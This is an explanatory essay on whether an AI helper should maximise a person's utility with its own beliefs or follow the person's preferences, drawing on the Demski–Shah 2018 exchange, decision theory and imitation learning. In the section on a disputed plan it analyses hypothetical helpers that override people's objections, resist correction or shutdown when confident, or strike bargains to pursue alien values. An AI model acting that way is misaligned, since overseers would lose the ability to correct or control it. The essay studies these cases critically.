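# Should an AI helper maximise a person's true utility or do what the person prefers? Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning under unequal information

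## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system that acts for a person often knows things the person does not. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, disagree about how such a system should use that extra knowledge. It could use what it knows to pursue what the person ultimately values, or it could do what the person would want it to do, given what the person knows. Both aims lead to the same actions as long as the system and the person agree about the facts. The dispute is about whose beliefs the system should act on when they disagree.

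Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, put a simple case in the comments under Abram Demski's post *Policy Alignment* (2018). An AI knows the winning numbers of a lottery, perhaps because it has run a very complex simulation of the world, and it cannot explain this to the human being it serves. That human being does not know that it knows, and would rather it did not buy a ticket. Shah thought it should buy one all the same. Call the human being in such a case the person, and the AI system the helper. (The literature also says "principal" for the person and "robot", "assistant" or "agent" for the helper.)

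Whether the ticket is worth buying depends on two things. One is probability, how likely each outcome is. The other is utility, a number for how much the person values each outcome, whatever its likelihood. Expected utility combines them: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability under a given action, and add up the results. In symbols, with $s$ ranging over complete states of the world,

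$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} P(s\mid a)\,U(s).$$

Suppose the ticket costs 2 dollars, the prize is a million dollars, and the person values every dollar equally, so we can measure utility in dollars. The person gives any particular ticket one chance in ten million of winning, so buying one has an expected utility of 0.10 − 2, a loss of 1.90 dollars. The helper is 99 per cent sure it knows the winning number, so by its beliefs buying that ticket has an expected utility of 990,000 − 2, or 989,998 dollars. Both calculations use the same utilities and differ only in the probability of winning.

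### Five things a helper could act on

"Do what the person wants" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separated instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as possible targets for an AI system, and argued that the differences between them are significant. For a helper that knows more than the person, five candidates matter most, and they lead to different choices about the ticket.

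| The helper acts on | What that is | Does it buy the ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| A literal order | The words of the instruction | No, if the order is "never gamble"; an order about something else settles nothing |
| The person's preference about one action | Whether they want this ticket, going by what they know now | No |
| Their preference about the helper's policy | The rule they want the helper to follow, whatever evidence it receives | Yes or no, depending on how far they trust such predictions |
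| Their informed preference | What they would want if they knew what the helper knows | Yes |
| Their utility function | Their ranking of outcomes, with no beliefs attached | No answer until somebody supplies probabilities |

Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against AI that follows instructions with extreme literalism, and gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for.

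A policy is a rule that specifies an action for each situation, or for each piece of evidence received. "Buy ticket 31077" is an action, while "Buy whichever ticket the simulation picks out, if its confidence is at least 99 per cent" is a policy. A person can consistently reject the action and accept the policy, because 31077 looks to them like any other number, while the policy ties the purchase to the simulation.

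In Shah's case, the informed preference is hypothetical. He remarked that it would be better still if the AI explained itself, since he would then prefer the purchase, but he stipulated that it could not. The helper therefore has to estimate a preference that nobody yet holds. That preference depends on what the imagined person learns, since someone who learns that 31077 will win would want the ticket, but someone who learns only that a machine has announced 31077 might not. Informed preferences are an attractive target because actual preferences can rest on mistakes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists them separately from revealed preferences, those a person's choices display, and warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive.

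Unlike the other terms, the utility function cannot direct any action by itself. It ranks winning above losing 2 dollars, but to act on that ranking the helper also needs beliefs about what a purchase will lead to. The helper buys if it uses its own beliefs, but not if it uses the person's. A proposal to "maximise the person's true utility" is therefore incomplete until it specifies which beliefs to use.

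### The two aims in formulas

Demski wrote out both aims for an idealised case in which the person is perfectly rational and the helper knows their utility function exactly. Let $e$ be the helper's epistemic state, meaning all the evidence it has. Let $R(e)=a_i$ stand for the proposition "the helper takes action $i$ when in epistemic state $e$". Write $P_R$ for the helper's probabilities, $P_H$ for the person's, and $U_H$ for the person's utility function. A utility-maximising helper chooses what is best by the person's utilities and its own beliefs:

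$$R(e)=\arg\max_{a_i}\sum_{s} P_R\big(s\mid R(e)=a_i\big)\,U_H(s).$$

A preference-following helper does what the person, by their own utilities and their own beliefs, would want it to do:

$$R(e)=\arg\max_{a_i}\sum_{s} P_H\big(s\mid R(e)=a_i\big)\,U_H(s).$$

Demski called these "value learning" and "policy alignment". The formulas differ by one subscript and lead to the same action if the person and helper hold the same beliefs. The helper cannot compute the second formula directly because it has no direct access to the person's mind, and Demski counted any attempt to approximate it as policy alignment. Such a helper still has its own beliefs, but it uses them to estimate $P_H$ and $U_H$.

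The proposition $R(e)=a_i$ needs careful reading. It gives the person a fact about the helper's policy: should the helper ever be in state $e$, it will do $a_i$. It does not tell them that the helper is in state $e$. The person's sum therefore runs over worlds in which $e$ comes about and worlds in which it never does. If the choice of action affects neither the chance of $e$ nor anything in the worlds without $e$, the sum splits into two parts:

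$$P_H(e)\,\mathbb{E}_H[U_H\mid e,a_i]\;+\;\big(1-P_H(e)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_H[U_H\mid \text{not } e].$$

The second part is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The resulting ranking is the one the person would give if they learned $e$ and understood it as well as they could. In ordinary cases, then, it makes no difference that the proposition leaves $e$ open.

It does make a difference when somebody else predicts the helper's policy. Demski's first example is a version of counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from decision theory. Omega, an imaginary and very reliable predictor, looks up a digit of pi that the helper has in its database but the person does not know. If the digit is even, Omega asks the helper for 10 dollars. If it is odd, Omega pays out 1,000 dollars, provided it predicts that the helper would have paid in the even case. (The sums are only for illustration.)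 The person gives each case a probability of one half, so they value a policy of paying at 495 dollars and a policy of refusing at nothing, and they want a helper that pays. The helper refuses because it knows the digit is even and believes that paying would lose 10 dollars and bring in nothing. If the proposition had assumed that the person knew Omega had asked for money, the person would have known the digit was even and refused as well.

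Shah thought the helper should refuse to pay here, because it knows the digit and should keep the person from losing money. Demski conceded that the example would not persuade anyone who rejects paying in counterfactual mugging generally. The example is therefore weak support for following the person's preferences, since it depends on a disputed position in decision theory.

Another of Demski's examples involves no predictor and needs no special decision theory, only a person who remains unconvinced by the helper's evidence. The helper believes, on all the evidence so far, that a plan would be very good. The person believes it would be very harmful, and there is no time to find out who is right. The utility-maximising helper carries out the plan, but the preference-following helper does not. Demski thought the preference-following helper clearly acted better, though he granted that a utility-maximising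 helper might set up safeguards against ever reaching such a point, because people want a say in large decisions about their future.

### Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning

Both formulas assume that the helper knows the person's mind. In practice a helper has to learn about it, often by watching what people do, and Shah described the dispute in terms of two ways of learning. Both methods build on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In this setting, the utility function takes the form of a reward function, which scores each state or action. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define an optimal policy as one whose expected total reward is at least as high as any other policy's from every starting state.

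Imitation learning trains a system to act as a demonstrator acts. Its most direct form, behavioural cloning, treats the task as ordinary prediction: here is the situation, what did the demonstrator do? As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) set out in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner has $n$ recorded demonstrations, each a sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, and picks the policy $\pi$ that makes the recorded actions most probable:

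$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi\big(a^i_t\mid s^i_t\big).$$

This objective does not include a reward. The learner needs neither an explanation of the demonstrator's actions nor access to the environment beyond the recordings.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from behaviour the reward that the demonstrator pursues, so that a system can then pursue it. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, traces the formulation to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, who called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A common modern objective, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse, looks for the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best achievable:

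$$\min_{r}\left[\max_{\pi}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\beta H(\pi)\right)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s^i_t,a^i_t\big)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the best score any policy could get under reward $r$, and the last term is the score the demonstrator got. $H(\pi)$ measures how random a policy is, and $\beta$ sets how much that randomness counts. With $\beta$ above zero, the best policy is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses better actions more often than worse ones but does not always choose the best. Without a term like this, the problem has trivial solutions. As Alexander points out, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

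Researchers relate imitation learning and IRL in different ways. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat IRL as one approach to imitation learning, while Gabriel classes imitation learning under IRL. Shah contrasted the two, using imitation to mean, to a first approximation, copying the person's policy.

Imitation learning and IRL differ less than they seem to when nobody has private information. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, with unlimited data, their form of IRL over a set of rewards has the same solutions as maximum-likelihood fitting over the policies those rewards produce. Their setting has a single environment, and the recordings contain the states on which the demonstrator acted. Without these conditions, the two methods can lead to different behaviour. A helper that copies the person's habit of walking past lottery kiosks will walk past them too, while one that infers from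 the same habit that the person likes money, and plans with its own knowledge of the draw, will buy the ticket. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) lists this as an advantage of IRL, since a system that has recovered the reward may match or surpass the demonstrator, potentially under new conditions.

### The exchange of 2018

Demski's post came out of an argument with Stuart Armstrong, who had been working on the difficulty of inferring human values. Demski had claimed that an agent that learns a person's utility function and tries to optimise it is still not perfectly aligned with that person, and Armstrong challenged him to write down specific examples. The alternative Demski sketched came from a separate conversation with Andrew Critch. Demski first called it "policy approval", but disliked the name from the start because it sounded like "approval-directed agent",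 an existing term for something else. Wei Dai suggested "policy alignment" in the comments, by analogy with "value alignment", and Demski edited the post to use that name. In 2019 he included the post in *Alternate Alignment Ideas*, a sequence of what he called brainstorming posts on what it means for a system to help a human.

Shah (2018) summarised the post under its old name in *Alignment Newsletter #13* on 2 July. He disagreed with it, but added that he most likely did not understand it. He offered what he called a "strawman" of the post, that Demski was arguing for imitation learning over IRL, "which differ when the AI and human know different things". This argument seemed wrong to him. Demski replied that the analogy was fairly good but imperfect, since a preference-following helper can still do things the person would never have thought of.

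Shah and Demski disagreed partly about wording. Shah had taken the claim to be that an AI that perfectly optimises a person's true utility function is still not aligned with them. Demski corrected this to an AI that optimises the function in expectation, according to some prior, meaning the beliefs it starts from. He argued that utility is the real target and that expected utility is a stand-in, which can be bad if the beliefs behind it are bad. Shah replied that he would call the problem solved if one could magically give the AI the true utility function and true beliefs about the universe, even if the AI could justify none of it to anyone. Demski disagreed, because people would have no reason to trust such an AI and might reasonably want to shut it down. He wanted an AI for which there is a good argument that people should trust it. Shah generally agreed with that objective on practical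 grounds but remained unpersuaded by the theory behind it.

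## When a less-informed person would want the helper to use its own knowledge

How much a person must trust a helper before wanting it to act on its own beliefs depends on the stakes. Suppose a ticket costs 1 dollar and pays 1,000 dollars if it wins, and let $q$ be the person's probability that the helper is right when it is confident. The person expects the policy "buy the tickets you are confident about" to make $1000q-1$ dollars per ticket, which is positive when $q$ exceeds 0.1 per cent. Even someone who expects the helper to be wrong 99 times in 100 would want it to buy, since their expected profit is 9 dollars per ticket.

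Now suppose the helper is confident about a plan that gains 100 if it is right and loses 1,000 if it is wrong, measured in utility. When being right gains $G$ and being wrong loses $L$, the person wants the helper to go ahead if

$$qG-(1-q)L>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad q>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The plan has a positive expected value only if $q$ exceeds 1,000/1,100, or about 91 per cent. A helper with $q=0.95$ expects the plan to gain 45, while a person with $q=0.8$ expects it to lose 120.

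| | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | $q$ needed | A helper 95% sure expects | A person with $q=0.8$ expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 999 | 1 | 0.1% | +949 | +799 |
| Plan | 100 | 1,000 | 91% | +45 | −120 |

The person distrusts the helper equally in both rows. Both kinds of helper buy the ticket, but only the utility-maximising helper carries out the plan.

In Shah's lottery, the two aims agree for almost anybody. If a ticket costs 2 dollars and the prize is a million, buying is worthwhile once $q$ exceeds 0.0002 per cent, which is twenty times the chance of a ticket picked at random. Demski made a similar point in the comments under *Policy Alignment*. If a person thinks the AI is calibrated about lottery tickets, so that things it calls 95 per cent likely happen about 95 per cent of the time, they will like the policy of buying, and the AI will buy. He added that a person who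 thinks it miscalibrated has no reason to want the purchase. That is too strong for most lotteries, where even a badly miscalibrated helper is worth following unless its confidence carries almost no information.

The person's preferred policy can also depend on how confident the helper is. Suppose the person thinks the helper is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence, and 97 per cent of the time when it reports 99.9 per cent. They would want it to carry out plans like this one only when it reports 99.9 per cent confidence, where they expect to gain 67. A preference-following helper would apply that stricter cut-off, but would still use its own knowledge to decide which plans meet it.

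### Good's theorem on free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a general reason for wanting decisions to rest on more information. As *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* sets out the result, someone can either choose one of several acts now, or learn the answer to a question free of charge and choose afterwards. Good argued that the expected utility of learning first is always at least as high. With $E_k$ for the possible answers,

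$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a,E_k]\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_k P(E_k)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,E_k].$$

The left side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because a person who has learned the answer can still choose the act they would have chosen without it, and they switch only when they expect to gain.

Suppose the person gives the plan above an even chance of working. Carrying it out now has an expected utility of −450, so they leave it alone and get nothing. If they could first learn for certain whether it works, they would carry it out half the time, for an expected gain of 50. A test that is right 95 per cent of the time is worth 22.5 to them, because half the time the result is favourable and they then expect to gain 45. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time neither helps nor harms them, because even a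 favourable result leaves them less than the 91 per cent sure they need to be to carry out the plan.

Good's theorem concerns a person who learns something and then decides. It also applies to a helper that shares the person's utilities and has the beliefs the person would reach by adding the helper's evidence to their own. Letting such a helper decide is equivalent to the person learning the evidence and then deciding, so the person cannot expect to lose by it. This applies to Shah's lottery, provided the person would accept the simulation as evidence if they could examine it.

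The proof has several other premises. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, notes that Good and L. J. Savage, who also demonstrated the result, both assumed that people learn propositions for certain and revise their beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Graves extended the result to uncertain evidence. The result does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, which are better described by a range of probabilities than by a single number. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that such a person can have reason to avoid free evidence under several plausible decision theories. Few people have an exact probability that a complicated plan will work, so this exception may cover many of the people a helper would serve.

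The theorem also assumes that learning changes nothing except what the person knows. A free genetic test can leave someone worse off if their insurer finds out and raises the premium. The person's acts must also not affect which state of the world obtains, or be evidence about it. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false, and that people should instead make their acts depend on the answer to a question. They think gathering information is rational only when it is a way of doing that. A person who never learns the answer can still do this through a helper, because the helper's act can depend on the winning number even though the person's can't.

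### Total Trust

A real helper's beliefs may differ from those the person would hold given the same evidence. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) asked more generally how a person's opinions must relate to an expert's for the person to hand over their decisions. They define deference as preferring, for any decision, to use the expert's probabilities rather than one's own. The person must choose before finding out what the expert thinks, and the utilities remain the person's. Dorst and colleagues compare this to giving someone power of attorney. In the terms used here, the person would rather have a utility-maximising helper than decide alone.

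They proved that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Write $\mathbb{E}_H[X]$ for the person's estimate of a quantity $X$ and $\mathbb{E}_R[X]$ for the helper's, whatever it turns out to be. The person totally trusts the helper if, for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_H\big[X\;\big|\;\mathbb{E}_R[X]\ge t\big]\;\ge\;t.$$

If the person learned only that the helper's estimate was at least $t$, their own estimate would be at least $t$ too. Dorst and colleagues proved that this condition holds exactly when the person expects the helper's estimates to be more accurate than their own, on every measure in a broad class. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this result from accuracy about one quantity at a time to accuracy about all of them together.

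The person in the table fails the condition. Let $X$ be what the plan will bring. When they learn that the helper's estimate of $X$ is at least 45, their own estimate is −120. But a person can fail the condition and still want the helper to act. Suppose someone with $q=0.5$ hears that the helper is 99 per cent sure a ticket will pay 1,000 dollars. They estimate the payout at 500 dollars, while the helper estimates 990, yet they still want the ticket. A person needs Total Trust to hand over every decision, but usually needs less to hand over a single one.

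An example from the paper shows why the condition concerns how well the helper tracks the facts. Either *a* or *b* is true, and the person thinks them equally likely. The expert always gives 80 per cent probability to the false one. In a bet that wins or loses 1, the expert therefore always backs the wrong side, so the person is certain to lose 1 by handing over the decision, while choosing for themselves has an expected value of zero. If the expert instead gives 90 per cent to *a* when *a* is true and 80 per cent to *b* when *b* is true, the person does better to hand over. This holds even though the expert is unsure of its own reliability, a trait Dorst and colleagues call modesty.

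Trusting a helper's answers to yes-or-no questions is not enough reason to let it decide. Dorst had earlier conjectured that it would be enough if the trust extended to conditional questions ("if *p*, then how likely is *q*?"), but the 2021 paper contains a counterexample. The person gives three possibilities probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 per cent. A bet wins 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so the person expects to lose 0.26. The expert holds one of three sets of opinions, and the person does not know which. The bet's expected gain under those opinions is 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, so the expert takes it in every case. The person would follow the expert on any yes-or-no question, but given their own probabilities, they are right to make this decision themselves. The probability $q$ used above is therefore a simplification, which works because each example depends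 on one fact.

Even where Total Trust holds, the two aims can lead to different choices. *local trust*, a companion post to the paper, describes a forecaster called Alice, who is always 0, 25, 75 or 100 per cent confident of rain. If you learn that she is at least 75 per cent confident, you become 75 per cent confident yourself. If you learn that she is exactly 75 per cent confident, you go only to 70. Suppose we add a bet that wins 28 dollars if it rains and loses 72 if it does not, which is worth taking above 72 per cent. If Alice decides for you by her own beliefs, she bets whenever she is at 75 or 100, and you expect these bets to gain 3 dollars each on average. That is better than never betting, and much better than betting every time, which you expect to lose 32 dollars a bet because your overall probability of rain is 40 per cent. But you expect to lose 2 dollars on each bet she takes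 at 75, so you would prefer to bet only when she is at 100, and a preference-following helper with access to her forecasts would do that.

The two aims agree on every decision if the person would adopt the helper's probabilities exactly after learning all the helper's evidence. Philosophers call the corresponding rule for experts Reflection, under which a person who learns an expert's opinions adopts them. Reflection is equivalent to Total Trust when the expert is certain of being the expert and the person trusts the expert on every question. A person can't follow Reflection with a modest expert, who lacks that certainty, because the person learns that these are the expert's opinions, which the expert was unsure of.

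Dorst and colleagues worked with a finite set of possible worlds, exact probabilities, and acts whose payoff depends only on the act and the world. Most of their results concern trust on all questions at once, but they acknowledge that trust in real life is mostly local. People believe a weather forecaster about rain and ignore the forecaster's views on unrelated subjects. Similarly, a person could let a helper buy lottery tickets without letting it choose a medical treatment. For local trust, they proved that someone who would hand over all decisions on a question also totally trusts the expert on it. They only conjectured the converse, which is what a person deciding whether to delegate needs.

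### A plan the helper thinks good and people think harmful

Demski's case of the disputed plan is one in which this trust is missing. It rests on five premises.

1. The helper knows the person's utility function exactly, so they have no disagreement about values.
2. Neither knows strictly more than the other. Their beliefs differ on some specific issues, and after taking in all the evidence so far the helper expects many good consequences from the plan, while the person expects many bad ones.
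3. Nothing of interest depends on what the helper would have done in other circumstances, so no predictor comes into it.
4. There is no time to test the hypotheses on which they differ. The helper has to decide now.
5. The helper knows that the person expects harm and does not want the plan.

These premises determine what each kind of helper does. Demski's judgement that the preference-following helper acts better needs more support, because the helper believes that holding back gives up a very good outcome.

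Good's theorem doesn't help here, because the two parties started with different beliefs and still disagree after seeing the evidence. Suppose an onlooker thinks each is equally likely to be right. If a plan gains 100 when the helper is right and loses 1,000 when the person is right, the onlooker expects to lose 450 and sides with the person. If it gains 1,000 or loses 100 instead, the onlooker expects to gain 450 and sides with the helper. Demski did not specify the stakes. His verdict is persuasive for plans that would do great damage if the helper were wrong, but much less so when holding back is the dangerous choice, as with a warning that people refuse to believe. Defending it for every plan requires the moral claim that people are entitled to decide such things even when they are mistaken and overriding them would be for their own good.

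The lack of time also matters, because a utility-maximising helper that is 95 per cent sure of the plan has its own reason to test it first. Going ahead at once is worth 45 and finding out for certain first is worth 95, so the test is worth 50. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the test is worth only 1, so a very confident helper has little reason to wait. Demski linked this to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A utility-maximising helper can always resist people if it is sure enough that its plan is good and their opposition is irrational. A preference-following helper can believe its plan is good and still think that people would want it to accept correction on principle. Demski admitted that nothing guarantees it will think so, and suggested building in a strong bias towards accepting correction.

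Demski also considered two objections. The first is that if people want a helper to respect their beliefs, that wish is already part of their utility function, so a utility-maximising helper would turn itself into a preference-following one. Demski doubted this but was not sure. He thought such a helper could certainly cooperate with some simple agents without ever making the change. The second is that a preference-following helper needs beliefs of its own to estimate what the person wants, so the same large disagreement might return. Demski thought this danger was smaller, because the helper now goes wrong only if it misjudges the person's beliefs and utilities, and it does not carry out a plan that it knows people strongly disagree with. This reply is convincing for open disagreement, but it does not cover the case in which the helper wrongly predicts that people would agree.

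### A helper that nobody can check

Shah thought a helper with the true utility function and true beliefs would be good enough even if nobody could verify that it had them. Demski thought people would have no reason to trust such a helper. These views are compatible because Shah's is about how well a given helper will do, while Demski's is about what a person should want when they can't tell which kind of helper they have.

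Suppose that some helpers which report 95 per cent confidence are always right, while others are overconfident and right 60 per cent of the time. The person cannot tell them apart and gives each kind an even chance, so $q$ is 0.8. With a reliable helper, the disputed plan gains 100. With an overconfident one, its expected value is 60 − 400 = −340. The average is −120, the figure in the table. Shah stipulated a reliable helper, so the person does gain from the plan in that case. Demski's person doesn't know which kind of helper they have, and so has good reason to want neither kind to go ahead.

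Shah argued that Demski's position has an awkward consequence, that an AI which knew the winning lottery numbers but had no chance to explain how it knew would have to refrain from buying the ticket. The thresholds show that this does not follow, because the person would want the AI to buy the ticket even if they trusted it only very slightly. A modest record of successful predictions would earn that much trust without any explanation. Demski did say that an AI is aligned in his sense if it can explain, in a way people understand, why its beliefs must be right, but his remark about calibration implies that an explanation is only one way to earn trust. For plans that need $q$ above 91 per cent, though, a record from easier decisions may not be enough, and an explanation might be the only way to reach that level in time.

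The person's distrust may be unreasonable. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) examines when people should rationally defer to AI systems that outperform human experts, and warns that irrational scepticism could lead them to choose less reliable human judgements instead. It proposes a total evidence account, on which people weigh the system's output together with whatever else they know. A helper that follows the person's preferences depends on how well the person does this weighing. If a person puts $q$ at 0.8 when the record supports 0.97, the helper passes up a plan worth 67 on the better estimate.

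Wei Dai went further and asked whether a confused person's probabilities deserve any use at all. He was very confused, he wrote, about what his own probabilities should be, and might happily change them in any number of ways if someone gave him the correct solutions to various philosophical problems. There might then be nothing in them that he would want an AI to learn and use uncritically. He thought the answer depended on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, an AI should use its greater intellect to work out the correct ones. If they measure how much a person cares about each possible world, perhaps the AI should learn the person's and use those. (Whether belief and caring can be told apart at all is a separate problem.)

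Demski answered that a person who recognises such confusion has beliefs that would change a great deal in response to certain arguments. A helper that plans using those beliefs therefore acts differently where the arguments turn up, and may put a lot of computing power into searching for them. He made the same point about trust in reply to another commenter. If you trust an algorithm's beliefs more than your own, or would do so under conditions the AI can check, the AI can use those beliefs to pursue your utilities, because you would prefer that.

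This is a good answer for a person who knows they are confused and has sensible views about what would correct their beliefs. It does little for someone who is confidently wrong and would reject the correct argument on hearing it. Demski suspected that there was something less obvious to say about how far a person with given probabilities trusts other sets of beliefs. Total Trust, which Dorst and colleagues published three years later, is an exact condition of that kind, though it describes trust a person already has and does not establish whether they ought to have it.

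### When knowing more costs money

In the cases so far, extra knowledge could harm the person only if it wasn't really knowledge. Demski's examples with predictors are meant to show that true knowledge can also do harm. They draw on updateless decision theory (UDT). An ordinary agent revises its beliefs in light of the evidence and picks the act that is best by the revised beliefs. An updateless agent uses a fixed set of beliefs, called its prior, to choose a whole policy, then does whatever the policy prescribes for the evidence it receives. They mostly act alike, because the best policy is usually to use the evidence. They differ when somebody's treatment of the agent depends on what it would do in circumstances that may never arise. An ordinary agent's later decisions can then predictably conflict with what it would have chosen at the start. UDT removes this conflict by judging every decision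 by the prior. Demski saw preference-following as the same remedy applied to two parties, because it removes conflicts between helper and person by judging the helper's acts from the person's point of view.

In the counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi, Omega pays the helper if the digit is odd, but only if the helper would have paid Omega had the digit been even.

| Helper's policy | Digit even | Digit odd | Value to a person who doesn't know the digit | Value to a helper that knows it is even |
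|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −10 | +1,000 | +495 | −10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making the helper updateless does not change its answer. Demski assumed that it starts with a million digits of pi in memory, so even its prior gives no chance of the digit being odd. Over a hundred such games with different digits, half of them odd, a helper that always pays would earn about 49,500 dollars. One that refuses whenever the digit is even would earn nothing, because Omega foresees the refusals and pays nothing when the digit is odd. A helper could therefore do better for the person if it did not know the digits.

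Good's theorem does not apply here, because Omega's payments depend on what the helper would do, and knowing the digit affects what the helper would do. Dorst and colleagues' result does not apply either, because it needs the payoff to depend only on the act and the state of the world.

Shah asked why, if Omega's earlier uncertainty about the digit is a reason to pay, the AI couldn't reason the same way. Demski replied that both Omega and the chooser have to be uncertain. If the prior already predicts a request for 10 dollars, there is no reason to pay, so the answer depends on whose prior the helper uses. Shah still found it strange that a person who knew the digit would refuse, while a person who knew only that their AI knew it would want the AI to pay. The table explains the difference. For a person who doesn't know the digit, paying is part of a policy that may bring in 1,000 dollars,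 but a person who knows the digit is even also knows they can't get that money.

Demski offered another problem for readers who would not pay in any counterfactual mugging. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the helper will take half of the money, and $10 otherwise. The helper can press a button to take all of the money or half of it.

| | 1,000 dollars in the box | 10 dollars in the box |
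|---|---|---|
| Take half | 500 | 5 |
| Take all | 1,000 | 10 |

Whatever is in the box, taking all of it brings twice as much as taking half. With a reliable predictor, however, a helper that takes half finds 1,000 dollars and leaves with 500, while one that takes all finds only 10. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, taking half brings $500p+5(1-p)$ on average and taking all brings $10p+1000(1-p)$, so taking half is better once $p$ exceeds about 67 per cent.

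Demski supposed that the helper's database contains, from the start, a short proof of exactly what Omega does. A utility-maximising helper then knows how much the box contains and that taking less can only lose money, so it takes everything and gets 10 dollars. A person without the proof still treats the prediction as linked to the helper's choice, and would want the helper to take half.

Demski's text appears to contain a slip here. He says that a preference-following helper compares the two options by the person's expectations, but then writes that it quite possibly "takes all the money". Shah asked whether he had meant half. The argument requires half, because otherwise both helpers would do the same thing.

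Shah's main objection was that the examples show bad decision theory rather than a problem with the goal of maximising true utility. He thought a helper that leaves with 10 dollars when it could have had 500 is bad at optimising the true utility function, and that decision theory is entirely about how to do that well. Another reply in the thread argued that, in the box example, the helper's choice is already settled if the proof of Omega's behaviour is in the prior. If the proof is not in the prior, a utility-maximising helper with a good decision theory can get the 500 dollars. Demski answered that a helper might know Omega's prediction without recognising that it settles the helper's own choice, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. The helper would then treat the prediction and its choice as unconnected. He agreed that removing the proof from the prior would help, provided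 the prior still contained enough for the helper to understand the situation.

It is hard to decide how much knowledge to take out. Demski called the opposite danger being "too updateless". Suppose the helper starts from a Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about the world, and more to simpler ones. This prior contains no information about our world, so some strange universe might have a higher probability than ours. Its inhabitants, acting as other Omegas, could offer to pursue human values in their universe if the helper pursues alien values in most universes, including ours. If their universe has a hundred times the prior weight of ours, the helper gives up everything here for a gain that counts a hundred times as much. Demski did not think this scenario especially probable, but he found it plausible that some weird universes would outweigh ours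 in such a prior. A preference-following helper accepts the bargain only if people would approve of it.

Shah thought that this too was a failure to optimise well. He is right that the person's utility function is the same in all these examples, and that the helper's losses come from its prior. But a utility-maximising helper needs a prior. If its prior contains too much information, the helper loses money to Omega, and if the prior contains too little, the helper makes bargains with imaginary universes. Demski proposed using the person's prior. A utility-maximising helper that did this would be following Demski's formula for preference-following, so Shah's objection succeeds only if a better prior is available from somewhere else, and nobody in the exchange produced one. Demski did not claim that the person's prior was fully satisfactory. He accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted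 UDT, "which is not entirely", and he doubted that any fixed snapshot of a person's beliefs contains anything worth locking in forever.

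## What imitation learns when person and helper hold different information

In the cases so far, the helper already knew what the person believes and values. A helper trained by imitation has only recordings of what a demonstrator did. If it sees less than the demonstrator saw, two situations that called for different actions may look identical to it. If it sees more, it may notice differences the demonstrator could not have acted on. Shah described Demski's position as a preference for imitation learning, so it matters what imitation produces in each case.

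### When the demonstrator sees more

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, derived what a copier learns from a better-informed demonstrator. Let $s$ be the full situation, which the demonstrator sees, and let $o=f(s)$ be the part the copier sees. The demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_D(a\mid s)$. The copier's policy $\pi(a\mid o)$ can depend only on $o$, and training picks the one that minimises

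$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi_D(a\mid s)\,\log \pi\big(a\mid f(s)\big)\Big].$$

This penalty grows as the copier gives less probability to what the demonstrator does. The copier must use the same probabilities in every situation that looks like $o$, so we can group those situations together. For each $o$, the penalty then depends only on the demonstrator's average behaviour across the group. A standard result, Gibbs' inequality, shows that the copier minimises it by matching that average:

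$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a\mid o)=\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,\pi_D(a\mid s).$$

Here $P(s\mid o)$ is how common $s$ is among the training situations that look like $o$. The proof assumes that the copier can represent any policy based on $o$. More recordings don't help, because they only bring the copier closer to the average.

The average can be much worse than anything the demonstrator does. In a game that Weihs and colleagues call Poisoned Doors, a player faces $N$ doors. Door 1 pays 1 to a player who enters a fixed code and nothing to one who gets it wrong. The other doors need no code. One of them pays 2, the rest cost 2, and the good door changes at random from round to round. The demonstrator knows which door is good and opens it at once. To the copier every round looks the same, so it learns to open one of doors 2 to $N$ at random. Its expected reward is

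$$\frac{2-2(N-2)}{N-1}=-\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1},$$

which is −0.67 with four doors. A player who doesn't know the good door does best to learn the code and collect 1 every time.

The copier opens a random door, but a person who understood that it couldn't see the good door would tell it to use the code. Opening a random door also isn't good by the person's utilities, so the copier fails both as a preference-following helper and as a utility-maximising one.

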